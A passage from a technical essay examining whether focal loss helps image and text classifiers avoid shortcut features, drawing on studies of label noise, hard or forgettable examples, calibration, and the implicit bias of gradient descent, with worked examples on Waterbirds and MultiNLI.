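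Even without memorisation, the network may not learn anything about birds from a larger share of the gradient. Suppose it can't yet recognise shapes and can use only the background. With cross-entropy, it ends up assigning a probability of 99% to the label that the background suggests, which matches how often that label is right. With focal loss and $\gamma = 2$, the two groups' gradients balance at about 85% instead, so the network is less confident but makes the same predictions.

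The example also assumes that the second cue is a good one. Suppose it is a watermark that happens to match the correct label in all 10,000 photographs. The calculation is the same, and focal loss shifts the network from the background to the watermark. The network would then do well on gulls in forests, as long as they had the right watermark.

Suppose 100 of the 9,900 consistent photographs have the wrong label, for instance landbirds on land labelled as waterbirds. The network gives the true label a probability of 0.95, so $p_t$, which training calculates from the recorded label, is 0.05. These photographs supply 14% of the gradient under cross-entropy and 50% under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, slightly more than the 100 useful ones. They also push in the wrong direction, because both the shape and the background contradict the recorded label. In the simple network, these labelling errors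 in 1% of the data reduce the push on the shape weight from 114 to about 1 under focal loss, but only from 585 to 485 under cross-entropy.

Rajič and colleagues themselves warn that focal loss could be counterproductive on noisy data. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of label noise on a related method, which gives more weight to high-loss examples when it retrains a network's last layer. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 58.7% when they flipped 10% of the training labels at random. The flips created about 480 wrong labels, twice the number of images that break the shortcut.

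Correctly labelled examples can also reduce the share of the gradient that comes from examples contradicting the shortcut, if they are hard for unrelated reasons. If a network had a $p_t$ of 0.1 on the 261 MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule and 0.95 on all the other training pairs, focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ would raise the 261 pairs' share of the gradient from 1.2% to about two thirds. But if one in ten of the other pairs were also at 0.1, the 261 would get only 0.7%. Raising $\gamma$ further would hardly help, because they would make up only 0.7% of the hard pairs.

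## Whether hard examples are the ones that break the shortcut

Because focal loss relies on $p_t$ alone, the argument for it works only if the hard examples and the shortcut-breaking ones are largely the same. It is easy to assume that they are, because people use the word "difficult" for at least five different properties. Besides being hard or shortcut-breaking, an example can be:

- **Rare:** the training set contains few examples like it.
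- **Ambiguous:** a careful person could defend more than one label. Research on training dynamics also uses the word for an example whose $p_t$ swings up and down during training.
- **Mislabelled:** the dataset records the wrong label.

The table below gives invented but plausible values for a network that relies mostly on the background, with $p_t$ calculated from the recorded label. The last column gives the size of the gradient with respect to the network's raw score when $\gamma = 2$.

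| Photograph | Property | $p_t$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea | typical, shortcut-consistent | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| Gull in a forest | shortcut-breaking | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| The only pelican in the set, over the sea | rare, shortcut-consistent | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
| Sparrow in a forest, recorded as a waterbird | mislabelled, shortcut-consistent | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| Sparrow over the sea, recorded as a waterbird | mislabelled, shortcut-breaking | 0.95 | 0.0004 |
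| Gull over a sea hidden by fog | shortcut-consistent, faint cue | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Distant bird on a beach | ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Gull in a forest, memorised | shortcut-breaking | 0.99 | 0.000003 |

The pelican is rare but easy, because the water background predicts its label. The foggy gull does not break the shortcut, yet it has about 1,300 times as much influence as the clear gull. The largest gradient comes from a mislabeled sparrow. The other mislabeled sparrow does break the shortcut, but its wrong label matches the background, so focal loss gives it almost no weight. Most of the Western Meadowlarks that Waterbirds labels as waterbirds probably also have labels that match their backgrounds, since 95% of the birds labeled as waterbirds appear on water.

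So the properties can come apart. How often they do in real training is an empirical question.

### Simplicity bias

The best reason to expect shortcut-breaking examples to be hard is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple features before complex ones. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show this directly on Waterbirds. Every few passes through the data, they gave a network three versions of its training images of landbirds on land: the whole picture, only the bird, and only the background. The network's scores for the backgrounds settled much sooner than its scores for the birds.

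They also work out when this should happen. Their theory covers a very wide network that adds up a score from the real feature, of strength $\beta^c$, and a score from the shortcut cue, of strength $\beta^s$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples is shortcut-consistent. The margin of an example is positive when the network favours the correct label, and at the start of training its expected value changes at the rate

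$$\text{consistent:}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta^c + (2\alpha-1)\beta^s\right] \qquad \text{breaking:}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\beta^c - (2\alpha-1)\beta^s\right]$$

The factor $2\alpha-1$ is the share of consistent examples minus the share of breaking ones. Shortcut-breaking examples therefore get worse at first whenever

$$(2\alpha-1)\,\beta^s > \beta^c$$

In Waterbirds, $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the background only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If $\alpha$ were 0.6, the background would have to be five times as strong.

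When the condition holds, the expected loss early in training is, for a period, below $\log 2$ for every consistent example and above $\log 2$ for every breaking example. A loss of $\log 2$ corresponds to $p_t = 1/2$, so $p_t$ separates the two groups perfectly during this period.

This strongly supports the argument, but it leaves two gaps. The theorem does not specify how long the period lasts, and the two groups barely differ at its start. The perfect sorting also depends on every example having equally strong features. Fazla and Hashemi extend the theory to examples whose features differ in strength. In that case, a breaking example with a clear bird and a faint background can get easier from the first step, while a consistent example in which both are faint improves only slowly, like the gull in the fog.

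### Forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for shortcut-breaking examples in MultiNLI without using knowledge of the shortcuts. They call an example forgettable if the model gets it right at some point in training and wrong later, or never gets it right. They collected the forgettable examples for BERT and for two much weaker models, a bag-of-words model (which ignores word order) and a BiLSTM (which reads each sentence in sequence).

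They then checked whether two known cues, word overlap and negation, still predicted the label in these pairs. Overlap is the share of the two sentences' distinct words that occur in both, and negation is the percentage of hypotheses with a word such as "not" or "never".

| Pairs | Number | Overlap: entailment / other | Negation: contradiction / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 392,703 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 31.5% / 10.4% |
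| Bag-of-words forgettable | 63,390 | 0.26 / 0.30 | 9.9% / 11.5% |
| BiLSTM forgettable | 46,740 | 0.25 / 0.28 | 11.5% / 11.2% |
| BERT forgettable | 17,748 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 14.2% / 12.3% |

In the full training set, high word overlap is associated with entailment, and negation with contradiction. Both associations reverse among the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs, so difficulty helps identify the examples that break a shortcut.

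The last row matters most for focal loss, because focal loss weights each example using the model being trained. In BERT's own forgettable pairs, overlap no longer predicts the label and negation predicts it only weakly. Pairs that break the shortcut are more common there than in the full data, but the set also contains many other pairs.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then trained BERT on all of MultiNLI, followed by three more passes on forgettable pairs only. Its HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5% with the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs and to 68.9% with BERT's own. The same amount of extra training on randomly chosen pairs gave 63.6%. Accuracy on MultiNLI itself fell by a little over one point. The bag-of-words model's pairs still worked better when the researchers cut them to the same number as BERT's, so set size does not explain the difference.

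Three further results make this less encouraging for focal loss than it looks:

- Choosing pairs by their loss at the end of training worked less well than choosing them by forgetting, on both MultiNLI and HANS. The history of an example was therefore a better guide than its final $p_t$.
- Training on BERT's forgettable pairs alone, without the full dataset first, was a disaster. MultiNLI accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 74.7% for a random set of the same size.
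- Before the extra training, BERT could already tell many entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones, but only if it required a very high probability before answering "entailment". The extra training made the usual cutoff of one half the best one. Some of the gain may therefore be a shift in confidence and not a new understanding of syntax.

Which shortcut the hard examples break depends on the model used to find them. The bag-of-words pairs did not help on the "hard" MultiNLI subset, where a model that sees only the hypothesis fails. Forgettable pairs from a hypothesis-only model raised accuracy on that subset from 76.5% to 78.0%.

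### Data maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, keep more of each example's history. They record $p_t$ after each of $E$ passes through the data and compute its mean, which they call confidence, and its standard deviation, which they call variability:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_t^{(i,e)} \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_t^{(i,e)}-\hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

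Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Most examples are easy to learn (high confidence, low variability). A smaller group is hard to learn (low confidence, low variability), and a third group is ambiguous, meaning that $p_t$ keeps changing (high variability).

To see what each region is good for, they trained RoBERTa on a third of the data at a time and tested it on sets from a different source. These are accuracies out of distribution:

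| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 86.0 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 85.6 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 78.3 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 87.2 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 87.6 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 83.9 |

The task in WinoGrande is to decide which of two people or things a blank refers to, and in QNLI it is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Training on either kind of difficult example gave better results than training on the full dataset, which supports the general idea of concentrating on difficult examples. But the ambiguous third gave the best results every time, and focal loss gives more weight to the other kind, whose $p_t$ stays low. With $\gamma = 2$, an example whose $p_t$ stays at 0.1 has about twice the total gradient of one that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9.

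Most of these tests don't target a particular shortcut, so the results don't show that the ambiguous examples break shortcuts. The results also depend on having enough easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, the model did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples made training work again.

Some examples in the hard-to-learn region may be there because they are mislabeled. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, choosing examples that had been easy, and retrained. The flipped examples moved to low confidence so reliably that a classifier using confidence alone could pick them out perfectly from a balanced test set, while one using variability alone did much worse.

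They then applied this classifier to the original data and relabelled 50 of the examples it flagged and 50 of the others. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear to people, compared with 4% of the rest. In WinoGrande the figures were 67% and 13%. The classifier flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples in SNLI but only 31 of 40,000 in WinoGrande. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a measure of how much a model can learn about the label from the input. The hard-to-learn examples in SNLI score lowest, and many are mislabelled.

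### One score for two kinds of difficulty

Fazla and Hashemi raise a different objection. They argue that the usual difficulty scores mostly reflect the shortcut cue and reveal little about how hard the real feature is. Their main example is EL2N, the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. With two labels, this distance is

$$\text{EL2N} = \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_t)$$

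so it ranks examples in exactly the same order as the focal weight $(1-p_t)^\gamma$. When they removed the backgrounds from Waterbirds, the scores changed considerably. A photograph of a common bird can score higher than one of an unusual bird purely because of what is behind it.

A score that follows the background can pick out gulls in forests, as the argument for focal loss requires. But in thousands of other photographs the background matches the bird, and the score is a poor guide to which of these would teach the network something about birds. Focal loss reduces the loss on nearly all of them.

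They address this by computing two scores. First they train a model to be as biased as possible, for a tenth of the usual time. After each pass they weight every example by $\exp(-\ell/\text{median loss})$, where $\ell$ is its loss, so easy examples count more and the model relies more on the shortcut. An example's average loss during this stage measures how hard the cue is.

They then freeze the biased model and train a second one, adding the log of the biased model's probabilities to the second model's logits before computing the loss. If the biased model already gives the right label a probability of 95%, the sum strongly favours that label from the start, so learning the background again would barely lower the loss. The second model's average loss measures how hard the real feature is to learn. On Waterbirds, the first score, from the biased model, had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with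 the losses of a model trained only on backgrounds and 0.57 with those of a model trained only on birds.

To build a small training set, they first take the examples with a hard cue, then fill any remaining places using the second score. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this method with that of other ways of choosing images. In the coloured digits, the cue is colour. MetaShift shows cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and UrbanCars shows city and country cars on matching backgrounds.

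| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Hardest 20% by EL2N | 89.6 | 49.7 | 77.6 | 62.5 |
| 10%, shortcut-breaking first, using group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| 10% by the two-stage score | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

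In both Waterbirds and UrbanCars, 5% of the images break the shortcut, but training on the hardest tenth works well on Waterbirds and terribly on UrbanCars. Either the hardest UrbanCars images often didn't break the shortcut, or they were too hard to learn from without easier examples, as in the WinoGrande experiment. The second problem is less likely with focal loss because it keeps every example and gives the easy ones a small weight.

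The second score does not always help. Fazla and Hashemi used true group labels to find the shortcut-breaking images and their second score only to choose the rest. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was then 92.1%, no better than when the rest were chosen at random. On the coloured digits, it was 88.3% with the second score and 71.7% with random choice. Finding the shortcut-breaking images seems to be nearly all that is needed on Waterbirds, the most popular benchmark in this field.

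### Wrong labels

In the most direct test, mislabelled examples hurt focal loss no more than cross-entropy, even though focal loss should suffer badly from them if such examples are so often hard. *LiLAW* (2025) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-100 with clean labels and with random errors at a 50% noise level. Without the paper's own weighting method, accuracy fell from about 81% to 73.9% with cross-entropy and from about 80% to 74.1% with focal loss.

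This is probably a mild kind of noise, though. Random errors spread over 100 classes push the network in many directions, and much of the effect cancels out. Errors that all push the same way are more harmful. Ren and colleagues combined noisy labels with class imbalance and raised the noise from 0 to 50%. Standard training lost more than 40 points of accuracy, while their method, which uses a small clean set, lost 6. They did not try focal loss in that experiment. A two-label problem such as Waterbirds is closer to having errors that all push the same way, because every mislabelled landbird pushes the network towards "waterbird". Jo and colleagues saw a collapse on Waterbirds with only 10% of labels flipped, which fits this pattern.

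Waiting until later in training does not obviously help to distinguish mislabelled examples from shortcut-breaking ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels through Learnable Weighting and Centroid Similarity* (2023) tracked clean and mislabelled CIFAR-100 images through training with cross-entropy. The network fitted the clean images first, then began to fit the wrong labels too, and test accuracy fell. Mislabelled examples thus start out hard and become easy later in training, as do shortcut-breaking examples that a network memorises.

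### Bias, variance and gamma

In *A Mathematical Foundation for Robust Machine Learning based on Bias-Variance Trade-off*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) offer a theory of when extra weight on hard examples should help. They split a model's expected error into bias (the error of the average model over many possible training sets) and variance (how much the model changes from one training set to another). They assume that a more complex model has less bias and more variance, so an intermediate complexity is best. They call an example hard if its own best model complexity is higher than the dataset's.

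Write $E_i(c)$ for the error on example $i$ at complexity $c$, and $c^*$ for the best complexity for the whole set. At $c^*$ the slopes cancel:

$$\sum_i E_i'(c^*) = 0$$

More complexity would already hurt the easy examples, so their slopes are positive, and would still help the hard ones, so theirs are negative. With larger weights $w_i$ on the hard examples, the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i E_i'(c^*)$ is negative and the best complexity moves up. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for focal loss and show that a larger $\gamma$ moves it further. (Their version assumes that the best complexity is where bias equals variance, which is not true in general, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on it.)

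So focal loss should help when a mass of superfluous easy examples has left the model too simple. It should hurt when $\gamma$ is so large that the model becomes too complex and generalises badly. Noisy examples make this worse, because fitting them takes more complexity than is good for the task. One proposed remedy is to cap the weight:

$$\min\{(1-p_t)^\gamma,\ \nu^\gamma\}$$

With $\gamma = 2$ and $\nu = 0.7$, every example with $p_t$ below 0.3 gets the same weight, 0.49. This protection is modest, because a mislabelled example with $p_t = 0.05$ would still have 196 times the weight of an easy one at 0.95, instead of 361 times. Another suggestion is to use a negative $\gamma$ for datasets with too many hard examples.

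No experiments support the theory, and it does not address shortcuts. Greater complexity need not mean better features, because a network that uses the background for most photographs and memorises the exceptions is also more complex than one that uses only the background. Wu and colleagues also concede that an example's current loss is not guaranteed to be a good proxy for its true difficulty.

### When $p_t$ is a fair guide

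How far to trust $p_t$ depends largely on how many other hard examples there are. If a fraction $b$ of the training set breaks the shortcut, a fraction $h$ of those examples is hard, and a fraction $f$ of all the others is hard too, then the share of hard examples that break the shortcut is

$$\frac{bh}{bh+(1-b)f}$$

If 90% of shortcut-breaking examples are hard ($h = 90\%$) and 1% of the others are ($f = 1\%$), then 83% of the hard examples in Waterbirds break the shortcut, since 5% of its images do. In MultiNLI, where only 261 pairs contradict the overlap rule, the figure is about 6%. The real figure for MultiNLI is likely to be lower, because even if all 261 pairs were among BERT's 17,748 forgettable pairs, they would make up only 1.5% of that set.

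Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a network is more likely to learn the cue first when few examples contradict it. But the fewer there are, the more easily label errors, foggy pictures and awkward sentences outnumber them. The best case for $p_t$ is a dataset in which the cue is much simpler than the real feature and fails in a few per cent of the training examples, label errors are far rarer than that, and not many examples are hard for other reasons.

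Even then, $p_t$ is useful only after the network has learned the shortcut and before it has memorised the exceptions. With standard training on Waterbirds, the network eventually memorises them.

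## What focal loss does to confidence and to the ideal classifier

A network can memorise gulls in forests only because its training set is finite. With unlimited data and capacity, it could instead learn the best possible prediction for each kind of photograph separately. Working out that prediction shows what focal loss rewards, apart from the limits of the data and the network.

### The best prediction for one input

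Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of the same blurry photograph, 90 labelled "waterbird" and 10 labelled "landbird". The copies are identical, so the network must give each one the same probability of being a waterbird. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when that probability is 0.9, the true frequency. A loss is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal et al., 2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any $\gamma$ above zero.

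The gradient multiplier $g$ shows why. At $q = 0.9$, the cross-entropy gradients balance: the waterbird labels push $q$ up with a total force of $90/0.9 = 100$, and the landbird labels push it down with $10/0.1 = 100$. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ multiplies the first force by 0.029 and the second by 1.22, which leaves 2.9 against 122. So $q$ falls until the two forces are equal again, at about 0.694:

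$$\frac{90 \times 0.249}{0.694} \approx \frac{10 \times 0.985}{0.306} \approx 32$$

The same balance holds for any number of labels. If label $i$ has true probability $\eta_i$, the best predictions $q_i$ add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\frac{\eta_i\, g(q_i,\gamma)}{q_i} = \alpha \quad \text{for every label } i$$

where $\alpha$ is the same constant for all labels. Shah and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution. The ratio $g(q,\gamma)/q$ falls steadily as $q$ rises, so each value of $\alpha$ fixes all the predictions. Raising $\alpha$ lowers every one of them, so they can add up to 1 at only one value.

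The balance also preserves the order of the labels. If $\eta_i$ is larger, the ratio $g/q$ must be smaller to reach the same $\alpha$, so $q_i$ must be larger.

For a true probability of 0.9 and two labels, solving the equation gives:

| $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Shah and colleagues also bound the predicted odds when there are two labels. If the true odds are 9 to 1, the predicted odds lie between $9^{1/(\gamma+1)}$ and $9^{1/\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 2$, these bounds are 2.1 to 1 and 3 to 1, and the exact predicted odds are 2.3 to 1. Both bounds approach 1 as $\gamma$ grows, so the predicted probability of each label approaches one half. With more labels, the predicted probabilities also approach equality.

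None of this destroys information. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that a fixed formula recovers the true probabilities from the ideal predictions:

$$\eta_i = \frac{q_i/g(q_i,\gamma)}{\sum_j q_j/g(q_j,\gamma)}$$

Applied to 0.694 with $\gamma = 2$, it returns 0.9.

Shah and colleagues checked the theory on handwritten digits. They reduced each of 60,000 images to one of 16 coarse descriptions. With so many images and so few distinct inputs, this is about as close to unlimited data as a real experiment gets. They then trained a small network with $\gamma = 1$ to tell whether the digit was a 1, and its probabilities differed from the theoretical values by at most 0.017.

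### Very small probabilities

Focal loss always flattens the prediction when there are two labels, but not always when there are many. Rearranging the balance equation gives $q_i = \eta_i\, g(q_i,\gamma)/\alpha$, so focal loss scales each true probability by $g/\alpha$. Because $g$ peaks at moderately small probabilities, an $\alpha$ above 1 shrinks both the tiny and the large probabilities and raises those in between.

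Shah and colleagues call this over-suppression. In their example, four labels have probabilities of 20/51, 20/51, 10/51 and 1/51, and $\gamma$ is 0.2. The best prediction for the least likely label is 1.95%, slightly below its true probability of 1.96%. The effect can be larger. If ten labels have a probability of 9.99% each, an eleventh has 0.1%, and $\gamma = 2$, the best prediction for the eleventh is 0.083%, about a sixth too low. This is awkward because people often choose focal loss to help rare classes.

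Over-suppression matters little for the shortcut benchmarks, though. Shah and colleagues prove that it cannot happen with two labels, as in Waterbirds, and conjecture that it cannot happen with three, as in MultiNLI. For any fixed number of labels, it also disappears once $\gamma$ is large enough.

Focal loss can also make the ideal prediction for the most probable label higher than its true probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found cases of this with as few as five labels, although the overconfidence was slight and occurred only for $\gamma$ of 0.03 or less. Whenever the top prediction is between 0.5 and 1, it is lower than the label's true probability.

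### The decisions do not change

Perfectly minimising focal loss keeps the labels in order of their true probability, so a classifier that picks the top label makes the same decisions as it would if it had perfectly minimised cross-entropy. Charoenphakdee and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it means that perfectly minimising focal loss yields the most accurate classifier possible. This property helps less against shortcuts, because the most accurate classifier on the training distribution may use the shortcut.

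Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and a photo shows a blurry bird over water. The bird's shape favours "landbird" by 4 to 1, and the water favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1. If the two cues are independent given the label, the combined odds are 4.75 to 1 for "waterbird". The ideal classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 83% under cross-entropy and about 64% under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, so it predicts "waterbird" under both losses. If backgrounds later stop carrying information, "landbird" becomes the better answer, with a probability of 80% based on shape alone. Both classifiers would still predict "waterbird", though the one trained with focal loss would be less confident.

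Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that if the bird's shape is always clear enough to settle the label, the ideal classifier ignores the background, yet real networks still rely on it. They reproduced this with a linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always gave the correct label, another was a shortcut with ten times the scale that was right 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. After 50,000 passes over the data with cross-entropy loss, the model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

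So in the ideal limit, focal loss doesn't help when the shape is ambiguous, and no help is needed when the shape is always clear. Any real gain out of distribution must come from a departure from that limit. A network with limited capacity has to compromise between inputs, and the loss influences which errors it makes. With limited data, many networks fit the training set, and the loss may influence which one training finds. Training may also stop before it reaches the minimum, so the result depends on the path it takes. The argument about hard examples in the previous sections and its main rival are both claims about these departures.

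### Focal loss as a brake on confidence

The rival explanation is that focal loss works as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. On this view, stopping easy examples from pushing the network towards ever greater confidence matters more than which examples are hard.

Mukhoti and colleagues studied the problem in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Under cross-entropy, the easiest way to reduce the remaining loss on easy examples is to enlarge the weights so that all the raw scores grow. After the 150th pass through the data, the network's average loss on test images rose, entirely because it was becoming more confident on the images it got wrong. With focal loss, the rise was much smaller. The last layer's weights were larger under focal loss at first, but became smaller than under cross-entropy somewhere between the 150th and 250th passes.

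They also offer a mathematical argument. For an ordinary labelled example, and $\gamma$ of at least 1, it amounts to

$$\text{FL} \;\ge\; -\log p_t \;-\; \gamma\, p_t \log\frac{1}{p_t}$$

The first term on the right is cross-entropy. The second subtracts $\gamma$ times the correct label's contribution to the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. Reducing the right-hand side therefore means fitting the label while keeping some uncertainty. This suggests that focal loss does the same, but the bound is loose, so the evidence from the weights is more convincing. With $\gamma = 2$, the right-hand side is smallest at a $p_t$ of about 0.73, whereas focal loss keeps falling until $p_t$ reaches 1.

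Focal loss can produce more accurate probabilities than cross-entropy even though its ideal predictions are wrong. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain this as two errors that offset each other. Networks trained with cross-entropy match their training data well but tend to be overconfident on new data. Focal loss makes networks underconfident on the training data, so their confidence on new data ends up closer to their actual accuracy.

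Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the same explanation, and their experiments support it. If the errors offset each other, a network more prone to overconfidence should need a larger $\gamma$. On CIFAR-10, the best value they tried was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. When they trained the largest network on only a tenth of the data, the best value rose to 3.

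Komisarenko and Kull also show that undoing this flattening closely resembles temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a trained network's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. With two labels and $\gamma = 2$, it is almost the same as multiplying the raw score by 2.75. Temperature scaling never changes which label scores highest, so much of focal loss's effect on confidence could be added or removed after training without changing the predicted labels.

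Rajič and colleagues adopted the regularisation view after they found that focal loss made BERT less certain on MultiNLI.

### The calibration experiments

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of the examples right when it gives its chosen label a probability of 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ test examples into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

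$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Mukhoti and colleagues compared focal loss with cross-entropy on image and text datasets. The table gives some of their results with $\gamma = 3$, all in per cent. The "scaled" columns give the calibration error after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal | Scaled, cross-entropy | Scaled, focal | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, focal |
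|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.35 | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 4.95 | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.52 | 5.13 | 3.42 | 1.97 | 23.30 | 22.75 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32 | 1.87 | 5.48 | 1.87 | 49.81 | 49.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 17.92 | 8.67 | 2.39 | 3.51 | 26.68 | 29.26 |
| SST (film reviews) | 7.37 | 16.05 | 2.62 | 1.78 | 12.85 | 12.19 |

On the first four datasets, focal loss cut the calibration error by at least half. After temperature scaling, however, cross-entropy had slightly lower calibration error on CIFAR-10 and clearly lower error on 20 Newsgroups. Test error barely changed on the image datasets. On the film reviews, focal loss more than doubled the calibration error. That dataset has only two labels, and with two labels the ideal prediction under focal loss is always underconfident.

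They also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise. They used the entropy of each prediction to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones and scored the result by AUROC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. On the house numbers, focal loss raised the score from 61.7% to 96.7% with one network but only from 96.8% to 98.2% with another. On the noisy images, it raised the score by about five points with the first network and about one point with the second.

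These scores measure whether a network is less certain about unfamiliar images, not whether it classifies them correctly. A photograph of a house number, for example, has no correct label among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Testing a shortcut remedy requires checking whether the network correctly classifies images that do have a correct label, such as a gull in a forest.

Later work has been less favourable to focal loss, even on calibration. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found cross-entropy better calibrated than focal loss on most of 30 further datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) reports that focal loss was worse calibrated than an uncorrected baseline on a version of CIFAR-100.

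*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant comparison for distribution shift. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or of the region where photographs were taken. After they corrected the probabilities following training, no special loss consistently beat cross-entropy. Without correction, a combination of two other regularisers usually gave the best calibration under shift. Accuracy averaged over the classes was similar for all the losses. These shifts do not isolate a known shortcut, as HANS and Waterbirds do, but the result gives little reason to expect that changing a model's confidence will also improve its decisions.

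### Better calibration with the same mistakes

A model can be perfectly calibrated while relying entirely on a shortcut. For example, suppose a Waterbirds classifier uses only the background and gives a probability of 95% to the label the background suggests. On data like the training set, its calibration error is zero because that label is right 95% of the time.

On the balanced test set, the same classifier is right half the time, and its calibration error is 45 points. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ would lower its ideal probability from 95% to 75%, which would reduce the calibration error on this test set to 25 points. The classifier would still make the same mistakes, so accuracy would stay at 50% and worst-group accuracy at zero.

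Measuring calibration in several settings can reveal shortcuts. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be using a cue whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals. For a simple family of linear models, they prove that a classifier calibrated in enough sufficiently different settings must give every such cue zero weight. Focal loss doesn't provide this check, because it treats the training data as a single pool.

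Some evidence still suggests that restraining confidence can weaken a shortcut. Puli and colleagues observe that a model that relies on a shortcut has larger margins (raw scores in favour of the correct label) on examples that follow the shortcut. They tried four losses that penalise overly large margins and so encourage similar margins on all examples. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 70.8% with cross-entropy to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, where they also chose the settings without group information, it rose from 57.5% to between 70.3% and 76.7%.

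These gains make the regularisation explanation plausible. It partly overlaps with the argument about hard examples, because penalising large margins mostly affects examples that follow the shortcut, and focal loss gives those same examples less weight. But Puli and colleagues did not include focal loss in their comparison, and it restrains confidence less than their losses do. Their losses rise again once a margin is too large, which discourages further growth, whereas focal loss keeps falling as $p_t$ approaches 1, so it slows the growth of confidence without setting a limit.

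## Whether example weights change what a large network learns

Example weights matter most when a model can't fit every training example. A straight line can't pass through every point on a curve, and the weights determine which points it misses. A large network, however, can usually fit every training example. If it gives every correct label a probability of almost 1, its loss is almost zero under any positive weights. Many different networks meet this condition, and they may classify a new image of a gull in a forest differently. The objection to reweighting, including focal loss, is that training may produce the same network whatever the weights.

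### The linear case

The argument is clearest for a two-label linear classifier, which multiplies the input features $x$ by coefficients $\theta$ and adds up the results. For a label $y = \pm 1$, the margin $m = y\,\theta\cdot x$ is positive when the classifier is right, and the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of coefficients gives every example a positive margin. Doubling those coefficients doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite choice is best and the coefficients keep growing. The predicted labels depend only on their direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where that direction ends up:

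1. At large margins, the size of an example's gradient is close to $e^{-m}$ times the size of its input, so each update adds roughly $\sum_i e^{-m_i} y_i x_i$ to the coefficients.
2. As the coefficients grow, so do the gaps between margins. An example with a margin of 10 has 1/148 of the influence of one with a margin of 5. Once the coefficients have doubled and the margins are 20 and 10, it has 1/22,000.
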